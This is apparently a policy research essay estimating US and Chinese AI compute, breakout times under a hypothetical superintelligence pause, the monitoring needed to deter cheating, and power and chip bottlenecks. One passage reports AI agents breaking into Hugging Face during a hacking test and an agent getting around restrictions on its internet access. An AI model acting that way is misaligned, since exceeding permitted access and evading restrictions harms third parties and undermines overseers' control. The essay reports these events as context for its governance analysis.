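For a dash, the most useful figures include every chip a government could physically seize. That includes smuggled chips, which work as well as legal ones, but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the host country could cut them off. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China has about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western cloud services. A colleague who had not seen that number estimated 2.8 million from the work that Chinese companies do with AI. The agreement is encouraging, though the colleague admits that both could be wrong. Both totals overstate what Beijing could seize because they include rented chips.

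The best ratio for latent capacity is probably closer to 7 or 8 to 1 than to 16 to 1, but it is growing. The American share of newly supplied compute was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports the customs data.

The total is also growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything that all companies had sold by the end of 2025. These numbers may understate the growth that matters for a dash, because automated researchers would be doing agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch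 AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Where uranium is a poor guide

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang asked the United States to treat AI chips more like uranium. Centrifuges are a closer analogy for latency because, like chips, they do a certain amount of work per day and are not used up by it. But a state that wants a second bomb has to enrich another 28 kg of uranium, whereas a developer that has trained a model can use the same chips the next day to run it or to train its successor.

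A trained model is the closer match for enriched uranium, because both hold the results of work already done. Iran's stock of 60% uranium had already taken 98% of the enrichment effort needed for weapons-grade material, and a developer with an excellent model likewise does not start a dash to superintelligence from zero. But a model, unlike uranium, can be copied. The 2015 nuclear deal could limit Iran to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas because inspectors could weigh the stock, and Iran no longer had whatever it shipped out. A company that handed over or deleted a model could keep a copy on a few hard drives, and inspectors could not be sure that it hadn't.

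Civilian and military uses are also much further apart in the nuclear case. Power companies have no use for uranium enriched to 90%, and when Iran enriched to 60%, other governments could point out that hardly any civilian purpose required it. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep improving their models, since customers pay more for better ones and rivals are always about to release one. Commercial laboratories therefore already work at the frontier, and outsiders cannot treat a highly capable commercial model as a sign of a military program.

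Chips also lose their value much faster than uranium, which can be stored indefinitely. If compute sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, about 60% of all the compute ever sold will have been sold in the latest twelve months. A country that held 10% of the world's stock and received no new chips for a year would end the year with about 4%. Its chips would still work, but its position in a race would be much weaker. A nuclear hedger can stop enriching for a decade and keep most of its option if it retains its material and engineers.

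The largest difference is that nobody knows how many FLOP, or how many chips for how many months, would produce superintelligence. Inspectors and diplomats can calculate a breakout time for uranium because they agree on a significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235. Even an agreed compute threshold would soon be out of date. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

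If the significant quantity shrank at that rate, 25 kg this year would become about 9 kg next year and 3 kg the year after. Skilled bomb designers can manage with less than the standard quantity, but the physics of the chain reaction sets a minimum, and nobody knows where the minimum lies for AI. The stock of chips is also growing about 2.5 times a year. With algorithms improving about 2.8 times a year, the world's capacity to reach any fixed level of performance would rise roughly sevenfold each year, even without any government decision. The eight-month figure comes from data that end in 2023, so it may be too high or too low for today's methods.

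### Would the existing data centers be enough?

Researchers who study automated AI research disagree about whether better software alone could produce an explosion in capability, and what counts as latent capacity depends on the answer. If it could, a country with enough data centers already has everything it needs to build superintelligence. If progress would stall without more chips, chip factories matter most, and a blockade could stop the attempt.

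Whether software progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up or slows down depends on how much more research each doubling of efficiency takes than the last. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and take six months to make their software twice as efficient. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 4.5 months (6 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the third about 3.4. On paper, an endless series of doublings would fit inside two years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research, the second takes nine months and the third 13.5. At exactly twice as much, the pace stays constant. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reviewed past rates of improvement in algorithms and judged that they lean toward acceleration.

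The calculation assumes that more researchers always means more research. But staff at AI laboratories spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and a million automated researchers might just wait longer for the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether laboratories could replace one with the other as relative prices changed. In their basic analysis, researchers and compute were substitutes, which favors a software explosion. When they allowed for the fact that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the two became complements, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips. Neither result deserves much trust, because the data cover only four laboratories.

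The gap between the United States and China offers rough evidence of how much compute matters. Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress analysis in which a 16-fold advantage in training compute would put the United States about 13 months ahead, so each of the four doublings adds a little over three months. The actual lead is about six and a half months. The analysts attribute the difference to distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to 80,000 Hours, this helps Chinese companies about as much as having four times as many chips would.

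China has stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the hardware, but this is limited evidence that software can make up for a lack of compute. Some of that success depends on copying from laboratories that have more compute, and a country leading a dash to superintelligence would have nobody to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that a shortage of compute makes it harder to run experiments, which is the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu looked for.

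Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports an independent test in which agents worked on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both sets of results. If AI were already accelerating its own development, overall progress should also be speeding up. But the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch's estimate.

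None of this rules out a software explosion later, since the calculation above applies only when AI systems do nearly all the work. The Institute for Progress reached a similar view in an August 2026 report. It found empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but much less understanding of how far automation would accelerate capabilities. A cautious rival would have to plan both for a software explosion and for the lack of one. China could not rely on a blockade of Taiwan to stop an American dash to superintelligence, because the United States might already have enough chips. Americans could not take much comfort from Huawei's poor output either, because China's roughly two million H100-equivalents would be enough for about twenty clusters of 100,000.

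### What a pause leaves in place

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI responded on August 18 by announcing a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it was preparing for release, Axios reported. It also held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

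These pauses were real and probably expensive, and OpenAI meant them as safety measures, not to reassure China. An observer in Beijing measuring latent capacity would still have found almost no change. OpenAI kept its staff, code and trained models. Most of its chips belong to Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies, as Epoch AI notes, which could rent any idle ones to someone else. The large run held back in August was under way again ten days after OpenAI announced the halt.

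Fist and colleagues' preferred policy would work in much the same way. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They favor this partly because it would not slow ordinary uses of AI, but leaving those uses alone would also make the policy quick to reverse.

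The 2015 deal with Iran lengthened the time the country would need to build a bomb by limiting its centrifuges and uranium. A comparable agreement on AI would have to take chips out of service in a way that was slow to undo. Paying customers would lose the use of those chips, and developers would still have copies of their models.

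## How long a breakout would take

Barnett and Scher define AI breakout time as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in breach of an agreement or without monitors seeing. This definition is looser than the nuclear one, because AI has no equivalent of the rough amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb. They apply the term to reaching a particular capability, carrying out a training run above a permitted size, or building a working chip factory, and they list most of these times as research questions without estimating them.

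Deterrence by sabotage depends on how long a breakout would take. Its proponents argue that countries can hold back one another's AI development only if each can detect and stop a dangerous project before its rival finishes it. Better spying or inspection would help countries detect a project sooner. Governments could also slow a breakout by giving up data centers and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922.

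### Reassigning chips and building more

A state could break out by reassigning chips that already serve customers to a dash to superintelligence. It could also build new data centers, and perhaps new fabs to fill them, but it would gain no compute until these were ready. Iran had a similar choice between running its declared centrifuges on uranium it had already enriched and building a hidden plant. Reassignment determines how soon a dash could start, and building determines how much it could grow after that.

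Very little is known about how long the building route would take in secret. Barnett and Scher ask how many years China or North Korea would need to make a chip as good as the H100, and how much performance a state would lose by making AI chips in older fabs. They mention a factor of 1.3 or 5 as possibilities. To match the computing power of a million H100s, a state would then need 1.3 million or 5 million chips, and correspondingly more electricity and floor space.

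Reassigning domestic computing capacity could be very quick if the state already has good enough models. Barnett and Scher warn that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a country with limited compute. Countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, though Barnett and Scher concede that this looks difficult to verify. They also point out that a dangerous capability might need only a small amount of extra training on an existing model. A rival watching for a huge new training run would miss this.

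### A million chips

If a dash does need a huge training run, arithmetic gives a rough idea of its length. Suppose a state assigns one million H100-equivalents to the run and gets 35% of their rated speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The 35% is an assumption. Each day the chips would perform:

1,000,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

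A run of 10^27 FLOP would then take 33 days, and a run of 10^28 about eleven months. At 50% of rated speed, the 10^28 run would take under eight months. In the table, speed stays at 35% of rated speed and the number of chips varies.

| Chips assigned to the run | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Time for 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11 months | 9 years |
| 1 million | 33 days | 11 months |
| 2 million, roughly China's stock at the end of 2025 | 17 days | 5.5 months |
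| 14 million, the stock of the five largest American owners | 2.4 days | 24 days |

The bottom two rows are lower limits that no government could reach, because the chips are scattered.

The estimate also counts only the time after a million chips are ready to work together. Before that, the state would have to remove existing customers, connect the machines and recruit a willing team. The team would first run many smaller experiments to choose a design. If experiments took half of the chips throughout, the eleven-month run would take twenty-two months. Restarting a run that failed halfway through would add five or six months.

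Progress in hardware and methods works in the other direction. By the previous section's estimate, the world's capacity to reach a fixed level of performance grows roughly sevenfold a year. If a state shared in that growth and could not add chips to a run once it had started, it would finish the 10^28 run about a month sooner by waiting three and a half months and then starting with more chips and better methods. Unlike in the uranium calculation, the quickest route to the goal may therefore begin with a wait, during which rivals would see only ordinary commercial growth.

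These estimates don't give the time to superintelligence, since the compute it would take is unknown and one big run may not be the right measure. The million-chip estimate is most useful for checking claims about speed. For example, the table shows that a country with 100,000 chips could secretly complete a 10^28 run within a year only with a large improvement in algorithms.

### Plan A

How long a breakout takes also depends on how close the country already is to superintelligence and whether its rivals are still working toward it. These factors matter most during an agreed pause, when each side has to consider what would happen if the other broke the agreement.

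In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduced Plan A, the most detailed proposal for such a pause. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

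As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes the terms, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers. Developers may train models only in audited clusters and must open their research to scrutiny. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time on safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

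An earlier proposal would make a violation easier to define. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) suggests a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, while leaving today's safe applications alone. A cap on training would give inspectors a threshold similar to the 25 kg of uranium-235, and breakout time would be the time needed to finish a run above the cap. Better algorithms would make the cap less meaningful each year.

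A state could also cheat with chips it had never declared. In an interview with 80,000 Hours summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in data centers that governments could declare, and he thinks a covert project could not keep pace with the declared ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

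The remaining 1% or 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. By the arithmetic above, that many in one place could finish a 10^27 run in four to five and a half months. They are not in one place, and no single government controls them all. However, both the total stock and 1% of it will be far larger by 2035. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the scenario team had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team's modeling of them is still substantially uncertain.

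### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to find out how long a pause like this could last before cheating became too tempting. He measures AI capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do all the engineering work in machine learning, which the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder milestone. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a leading country running at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months, because better AI speeds up the research that improves it.

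The other country, the follower, starts six months behind and advances in two ways. It does research of its own, at a speed Gan calls a. It also learns from the leader by diffusion, which covers published methods, stolen secrets and models trained on the leader's outputs. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If G is the gap and δ is that share, then:

follower's speed = a + δG

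If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to learn, and in the end the follower has to rely mostly on its own research. Solving the equation for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, so u compares the follower's progress from diffusion at that moment with the progress it makes by itself.

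Suppose the starting gap is 100 units, diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research closes another 3.4 units a month. The follower initially gains 16.7 units a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so after six months 31 units remain, diffusion closes only about 4 units a month, and the rest takes another six months. The formula gives the same total, since u is 3.9 and ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133 is 12. A leader that halts with a six-month lead therefore stays ahead for about a year.

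The 100 units in that example are my own choice. The other figures follow from two guesses by the AI Futures Project, a lead of 4 to 8 months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months.

 

Gan worked backwards from those guesses to calculate how much of the follower's early progress must come from diffusion. The share is 80% with a six-month lead, 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. In his full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's early progress. Nobody has measured that rate or that share for China.

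### Why the time to respond shrinks

Under an agreed pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader stays paused until it detects the breach and restarts its own program. The leader stays ahead only if detection and restarting together take less time than the follower needs to catch up. Gan defines the leader's response window as the catch-up time minus the restart time.

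The window would shrink during a pause because companies would keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. After a year, compute would have quadrupled, so a secret program launched then would do its own research twice as fast as one launched on the first day. Diffusion would be no faster, because the program could learn no more from the leader's frozen models. Under these assumptions, catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

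The table adds two other cases from Gan's paper. In one, the follower has as much compute as the leader but learns nothing from the leader. In the other, the leader cheats and goes from the bottom of the scale to the top.

| Breakout begins | Follower catches up with the leader | Follower with equal compute catches up | Leader completes the whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 months | 4.4 months | 18.0 months |
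| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 2.4 months | 11.2 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.2 months | 6.5 months |

A follower with equal compute needs only 4.4 months because it repeats six months of the leader's work with more chips than the leader had at the time. The leader's breakout time should worry its rivals at least as much. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the top of the scale 3.6 months later, compared with 18 months for the same progress without the pause. Its breakout time would shrink this much even if both countries kept every promise.

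If a pause stops training but lets the stock of chips grow, a breakout takes less time the longer the pause lasts. It would be like a nuclear deal that froze Iran's uranium stockpile but let Iran install unlimited centrifuges. A detection standard that is fast enough in the first month will therefore be too slow by the twelfth. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have met a one-year standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

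### How much monitoring would deter a breakout

Detecting a breach in time helps only if the prospect of detection makes cheating unattractive. Gan models this as a game between two governments that each choose to pause or secretly advance, and assigns each outcome a payoff.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 20% | 3.2 |
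| Both countries race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each government and strategic control is worth 4. The two governments share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. Development reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0.

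If inspectors catch a cheater in time, its rival restarts and the cheater gets the racing payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. To reach 32% within a 12-month window, monitoring has to expose an active cheater in about 31 months on average, or about 15 months if the window is 5.74 months. The required detection rate is inversely proportional to the window, so the equal-compute follower, with its 4.4 months, needs a rate about 2.7 times as high as the follower in the main example.

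Monitoring also costs money, and neither government will spend more on it than it gains by avoiding the race, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At the cost Gan assumes, that budget pays for an average of one finding every 18 months. This deters cheating as long as the window is at least 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time drops below that threshold 18.9 months into the pause. Until then cooperation is supportable, meaning both governments would join voluntarily and neither would gain by cheating. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than either government gains by avoiding the race.

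How long cooperation lasts is very sensitive to the price of monitoring. At half the baseline price, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and at twice the baseline price, the two governments would never agree to a pause. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, the governments would not agree at the baseline price, but they could at half that price.

Slow decisions also shorten the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to 14.8, and if it needs two, to 10.9. One critique of Plan A, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan goes into great detail about making compute visible to both governments but contains no decision procedures. In Gan's model, two months of argument over whether an odd reading amounts to a violation would shorten the agreement by eight months.

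A government may also want monitoring to do more than make cheating a bad bet. At the minimum level needed for that, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, or roughly three and a half times the most that either government would pay for under Gan's assumptions. Defense ministries usually plan for what a rival could do as well as what it would gain, so I expect they would find the minimum hard to accept.

 

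### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls his numbers illustrative. His 18-month takeoff comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which also supplies a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed and a 40% chance under strict regulation. AI Futures Project says it is "highly uncertain" and gives the figures "for the sake of example". When Gan doubles the takeoff to 36 months, the last supportable date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

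The payoffs matter much more. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and he assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, while his own simulation gives 80%. With the simulated risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart would not be credible until about six months of safety research had made a race more survivable, and cooperation could be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When he instead assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, governments have less to gain from a pause, and the agreement lasts about three days at the baseline price of monitoring.

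Gan's follower is also probably weaker than China. Its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which in his model is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. The estimates in the previous section give China somewhere between a sixteenth and a seventh of American compute. Under Gan's square-root rule, its own research would then run at 25% to 38% of the American pace. He works out two cases close to that range, keeping the six-month lag:

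- At 27% of the leader's pace, the follower catches up in 9.1 months at the start of the pause, and cooperation lasts until month 8.0.
- At 42%, it catches up in 7.6 months, and cooperation lasts until month 2.5.

Chinese developers may get less out of each chip than American developers do, and they divide their chips among several competing companies, so the true figure could be lower. Even so, the chip counts suggest an agreement that expires well before month 18.9.

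Gan assumes that the leader has lost its position once the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. But in his simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is in front, and its own research is slow. The breakout therefore doesn't decide who reaches the top first in this scenario, but it matters if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower could use its better models for cyberattacks on the leader before the leader recovered.

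The leader's breakout would still matter if only arriving first counted. With the same payoffs, Gan's formula for a country that has to complete the whole scale gives a last supportable date of about month 23. China would then have less reason to cheat and more reason to fear that the United States would.

These dates may not apply directly to Plan A, because Gan's pause begins at the bottom of his scale and lasts three years, while Plan A's begins when AI matches top human experts and lasts five. In his model, research near the top of the scale is ten times as productive for the same compute, so a secret program might need much less time there. Some progress would also continue during a real pause. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might generate training data in advance for later use, and that people would keep making models cheaper to run. Gan's model includes neither, and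 both would shorten a breakout.

If the agreement also required both countries to do the same amount of safety research, the pause would be worth more to each of them, and Gan estimates that cooperation would last longer, until month 25.5. Slowing the follower's research or the spread of the leader's methods would also lengthen the catch-up time, which is relevant to export controls.

Despite all these changes, a country that starts with some time to respond has less by month 24 in every case Gan examines, always because compute grows. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, which is between the 2.6-fold and 4.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured for two kinds of computing capacity. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months until growth resumed. Stopping that growth would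 require limits on how many chips companies could install, which a pause on training alone does not include.

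## Electric power, chips and construction time as limits on a dash

In Gan's model, the time to respond to a breakout shrinks because compute keeps growing, so anything that slows that growth would allow more time to respond. Electricity is the limit people mention most. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a March 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, described electricity supply as "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. If that still holds, the United States would struggle to add computing capacity to a dash once it had begun, and China, which builds power stations much faster, would have an advantage that chip counts don't include.

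Chips already in use have electricity, cooling and buildings, so a government could reassign them from advertising or office software without building new power stations. It might, however, need to gather them in one place. AI data centers worldwide had about 30 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Divided among the 16 million H100-equivalents then running, that is a little under 2 kilowatts each, so a million of them in one place would need nearly 2 GW, roughly the output of two typical nuclear plants.

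Few sites are near that size, but the largest are growing quickly. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site had 80,000 H100-equivalents of compute in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. At that pace, one site would hold a million by about the end of 2026. A government could also spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build bigger single sites first.

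Expansion is harder because a new site needs chips, a building, transformers and a source of power, and it cannot open until the last of these is ready. Suppose the chips take 12 months, the building 18 and the transformers 30. The chips would then sit unused for 18 months, and paying extra to get them sooner would not open the site any earlier.

### How long each part takes

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a 100-megawatt American data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation. The table combines the study's figures for power equipment with Epoch AI's for chips, very large sites and fabs.

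| What the builder needs | Usual time in the United States | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months | Renting up to a few thousand takes days |
| A data center of 100 megawatts | about 24 months | Generators on site |
| A data center above 1 GW | 2 to 3 years | Opening one building at a time |
| A large transformer | over 2 years on average, up to 5 | A place at the front of the maker's queue |
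| A large gas turbine | 2 to 3 years or more | Smaller turbines, in 18 to 24 months |
| A new power station on the grid | about 5 years | Looser connection rules: 2 to 3 years in Texas |
| A major upgrade of a fab | about 2 years | Very little, since the machines alone take 12 to 18 months |
| A new advanced fab | 4 to 5 years | Faster permits, since construction takes about 3 of those years |

A million H100-equivalents would finish a 10^28 FLOP run in about eleven months. A data center begun on the day of the breakout would open about two years later, roughly a year after the run ended. New construction therefore helps only if the dash lasts two years or more. A shorter dash has to rely on chips already running and sites already under construction.

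Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, had only 0.3 GW operating in April 2026, all of it in Abilene, Texas. Six more American sites were under construction, and Epoch AI projected more than 9 GW by 2029. By September, Oracle had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings.

Determined builders can finish data centers faster than usual. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Builders can also afford to pay more for faster power, since Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts power generation at about 7% of a data center's cost. It calculates that the three largest turbine makers expect about $100 billion in revenue over five years from roughly 100 GW of turbines, and invest about $5 billion a year. If buyers paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover twenty years of that investment. A government could also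 order manufacturers to serve its projects first, as the American Defense Production Act allows for some scarce goods.

Workers may be harder to find than turbines. The 1.2 GW campus at Abilene has over 5,000 workers, so at the same ratio 100 GW would take about 417,000 people at once. The United States has around 800,000 electricians, most of whom already have jobs.

Epoch AI argues that these delays will slow the growth of compute even if demand stays strong. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it, as the developer moves from renting chips to constructing data centers and eventually to financing fabs. Few investors will commit a trillion dollars at once, so investment comes in stages, with investors waiting for returns on one before paying for the next. Longer stages therefore delay each decision. If OpenAI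 had stayed on its trend at the time, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the added delays moved that to about 2035.

A government in a dash would avoid part of this delay because it need not wait for customers to show that a data center is profitable, but it would still have to wait for electrical transformers. Epoch AI itself says an "AI Manhattan Project" might shorten the timelines, and that the added delay could be as short as four months for each tenfold increase. The slowdown is also hard to see in the data so far, as sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

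### Is the shortage in power or in chips?

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 but that chips replaced it in 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Its most heavily used production lines for AI chips have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025. Customers have booked all the output of its fourth Arizona fab, where construction has not begun. Memory is also short. Both shortages arose because TSMC and the main memory makers, cautious after earlier booms had left manufacturers with factories they could not fill, invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022.

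Other accounts from the same months still treat power as the main limit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its life, more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that his company's biggest problem was power, not a glut of compute. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* attributes much of the strain on the grid to congestion, in which crowded transmission lines limit how much electricity cheap power stations can deliver to where it is needed.

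Some of the evidence fits either a shortage of chips or a shortage of power. CNAS notes that renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago, but a shortage of buildings with power would also raise the rent of chips already installed. Refused chip orders are better evidence of a chip shortage, since a company that expected no electricity for more chips would have little reason to order them. Companies' statements also reflect their interests. TSMC's customers tell it that its chips are the bottleneck, which helps them press for a larger supply, and Latitude Media's *Who benefits from the AI power bottleneck* warns that power could become "a comfortable scapegoat" for AI companies.

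Chips and power can both be bottlenecks because they limit different things. TSMC and the memory makers determine how many chips the world gets this year, while the time it takes to get power determines which country can install them soonest. The main constraint also varies by company. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the bottleneck, "It goes back and forth." CNAS describes one reason for the swings. A company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, so chipmakers see less demand and build less, and chips run short when the power arrives.

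Electric power could again become the main limit on a dash confined to one country. CNAS notes that executives who name chips as the limit are already counting on data centers abroad, and that without those sites power might again be the tightest constraint. The American government would be in that position if it kept every new chip at home during a crisis.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) concludes that power will add "months — but not years" to construction. It estimates that American AI data centers will need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, assumes 100 GW to be safe, and identifies several sources that could supply it. Two turbine makers plan to produce more than 200 GW of gas turbines by then, solar farms could support perhaps 40 GW of data centers, and the existing grid has tens of gigawatts to spare outside peak hours.

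The turbine figure is the weakest, because turbine makers sell worldwide and one of them, GE Vernova, had sold out through 2028 by June 2026. Epoch AI replies that AI companies can outbid other buyers for turbines already on order. They probably can, and a government is even more likely to be able to, but this would delay the other buyers' power stations.

### Texas halts its connections

On August 3, 2026, Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the ERCOT grid, which serves most of the state. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that companies had asked to connect 474 GW of new demand, about 90% of it for data centers. That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Also on August 3, ERCOT stopped approving the start-up of new data centers of 75 MW or more, according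 to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers.

Texas had been one of the quickest places in the country to expand AI computing capacity. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, lets a new power station connect before transmission upgrades are finished, so connecting one takes two to three years there and five to seven elsewhere. The governor slowed American expansion over household bills, water and the reliability of the grid, concerns unrelated to superintelligence. He did so more openly, and at less risk, than a foreign saboteur could have.

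The regulator resumed issuing permits on November 16, but as of November 28 nothing public showed that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT was due to report on the audit by December 10. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, has promised a moratorium as soon as she takes office in January.

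The order had little effect on the capacity that a dash would use first. *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026) explains that the order did not automatically affect existing data centers, and projects outside ERCOT's area follow another process. The federal government could have seized or rented the chips in Abilene at any time during the pause.

Texas also shows why a rival should not assume that planned projects will be built. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it placed projects totaling 66.4 GW in its most secure category and left more than 300 GW out of its first study. Some developers had filed the same project in several places. An analyst in Beijing who took the 474 GW at face value would have counted about seven times the capacity in the most secure category.

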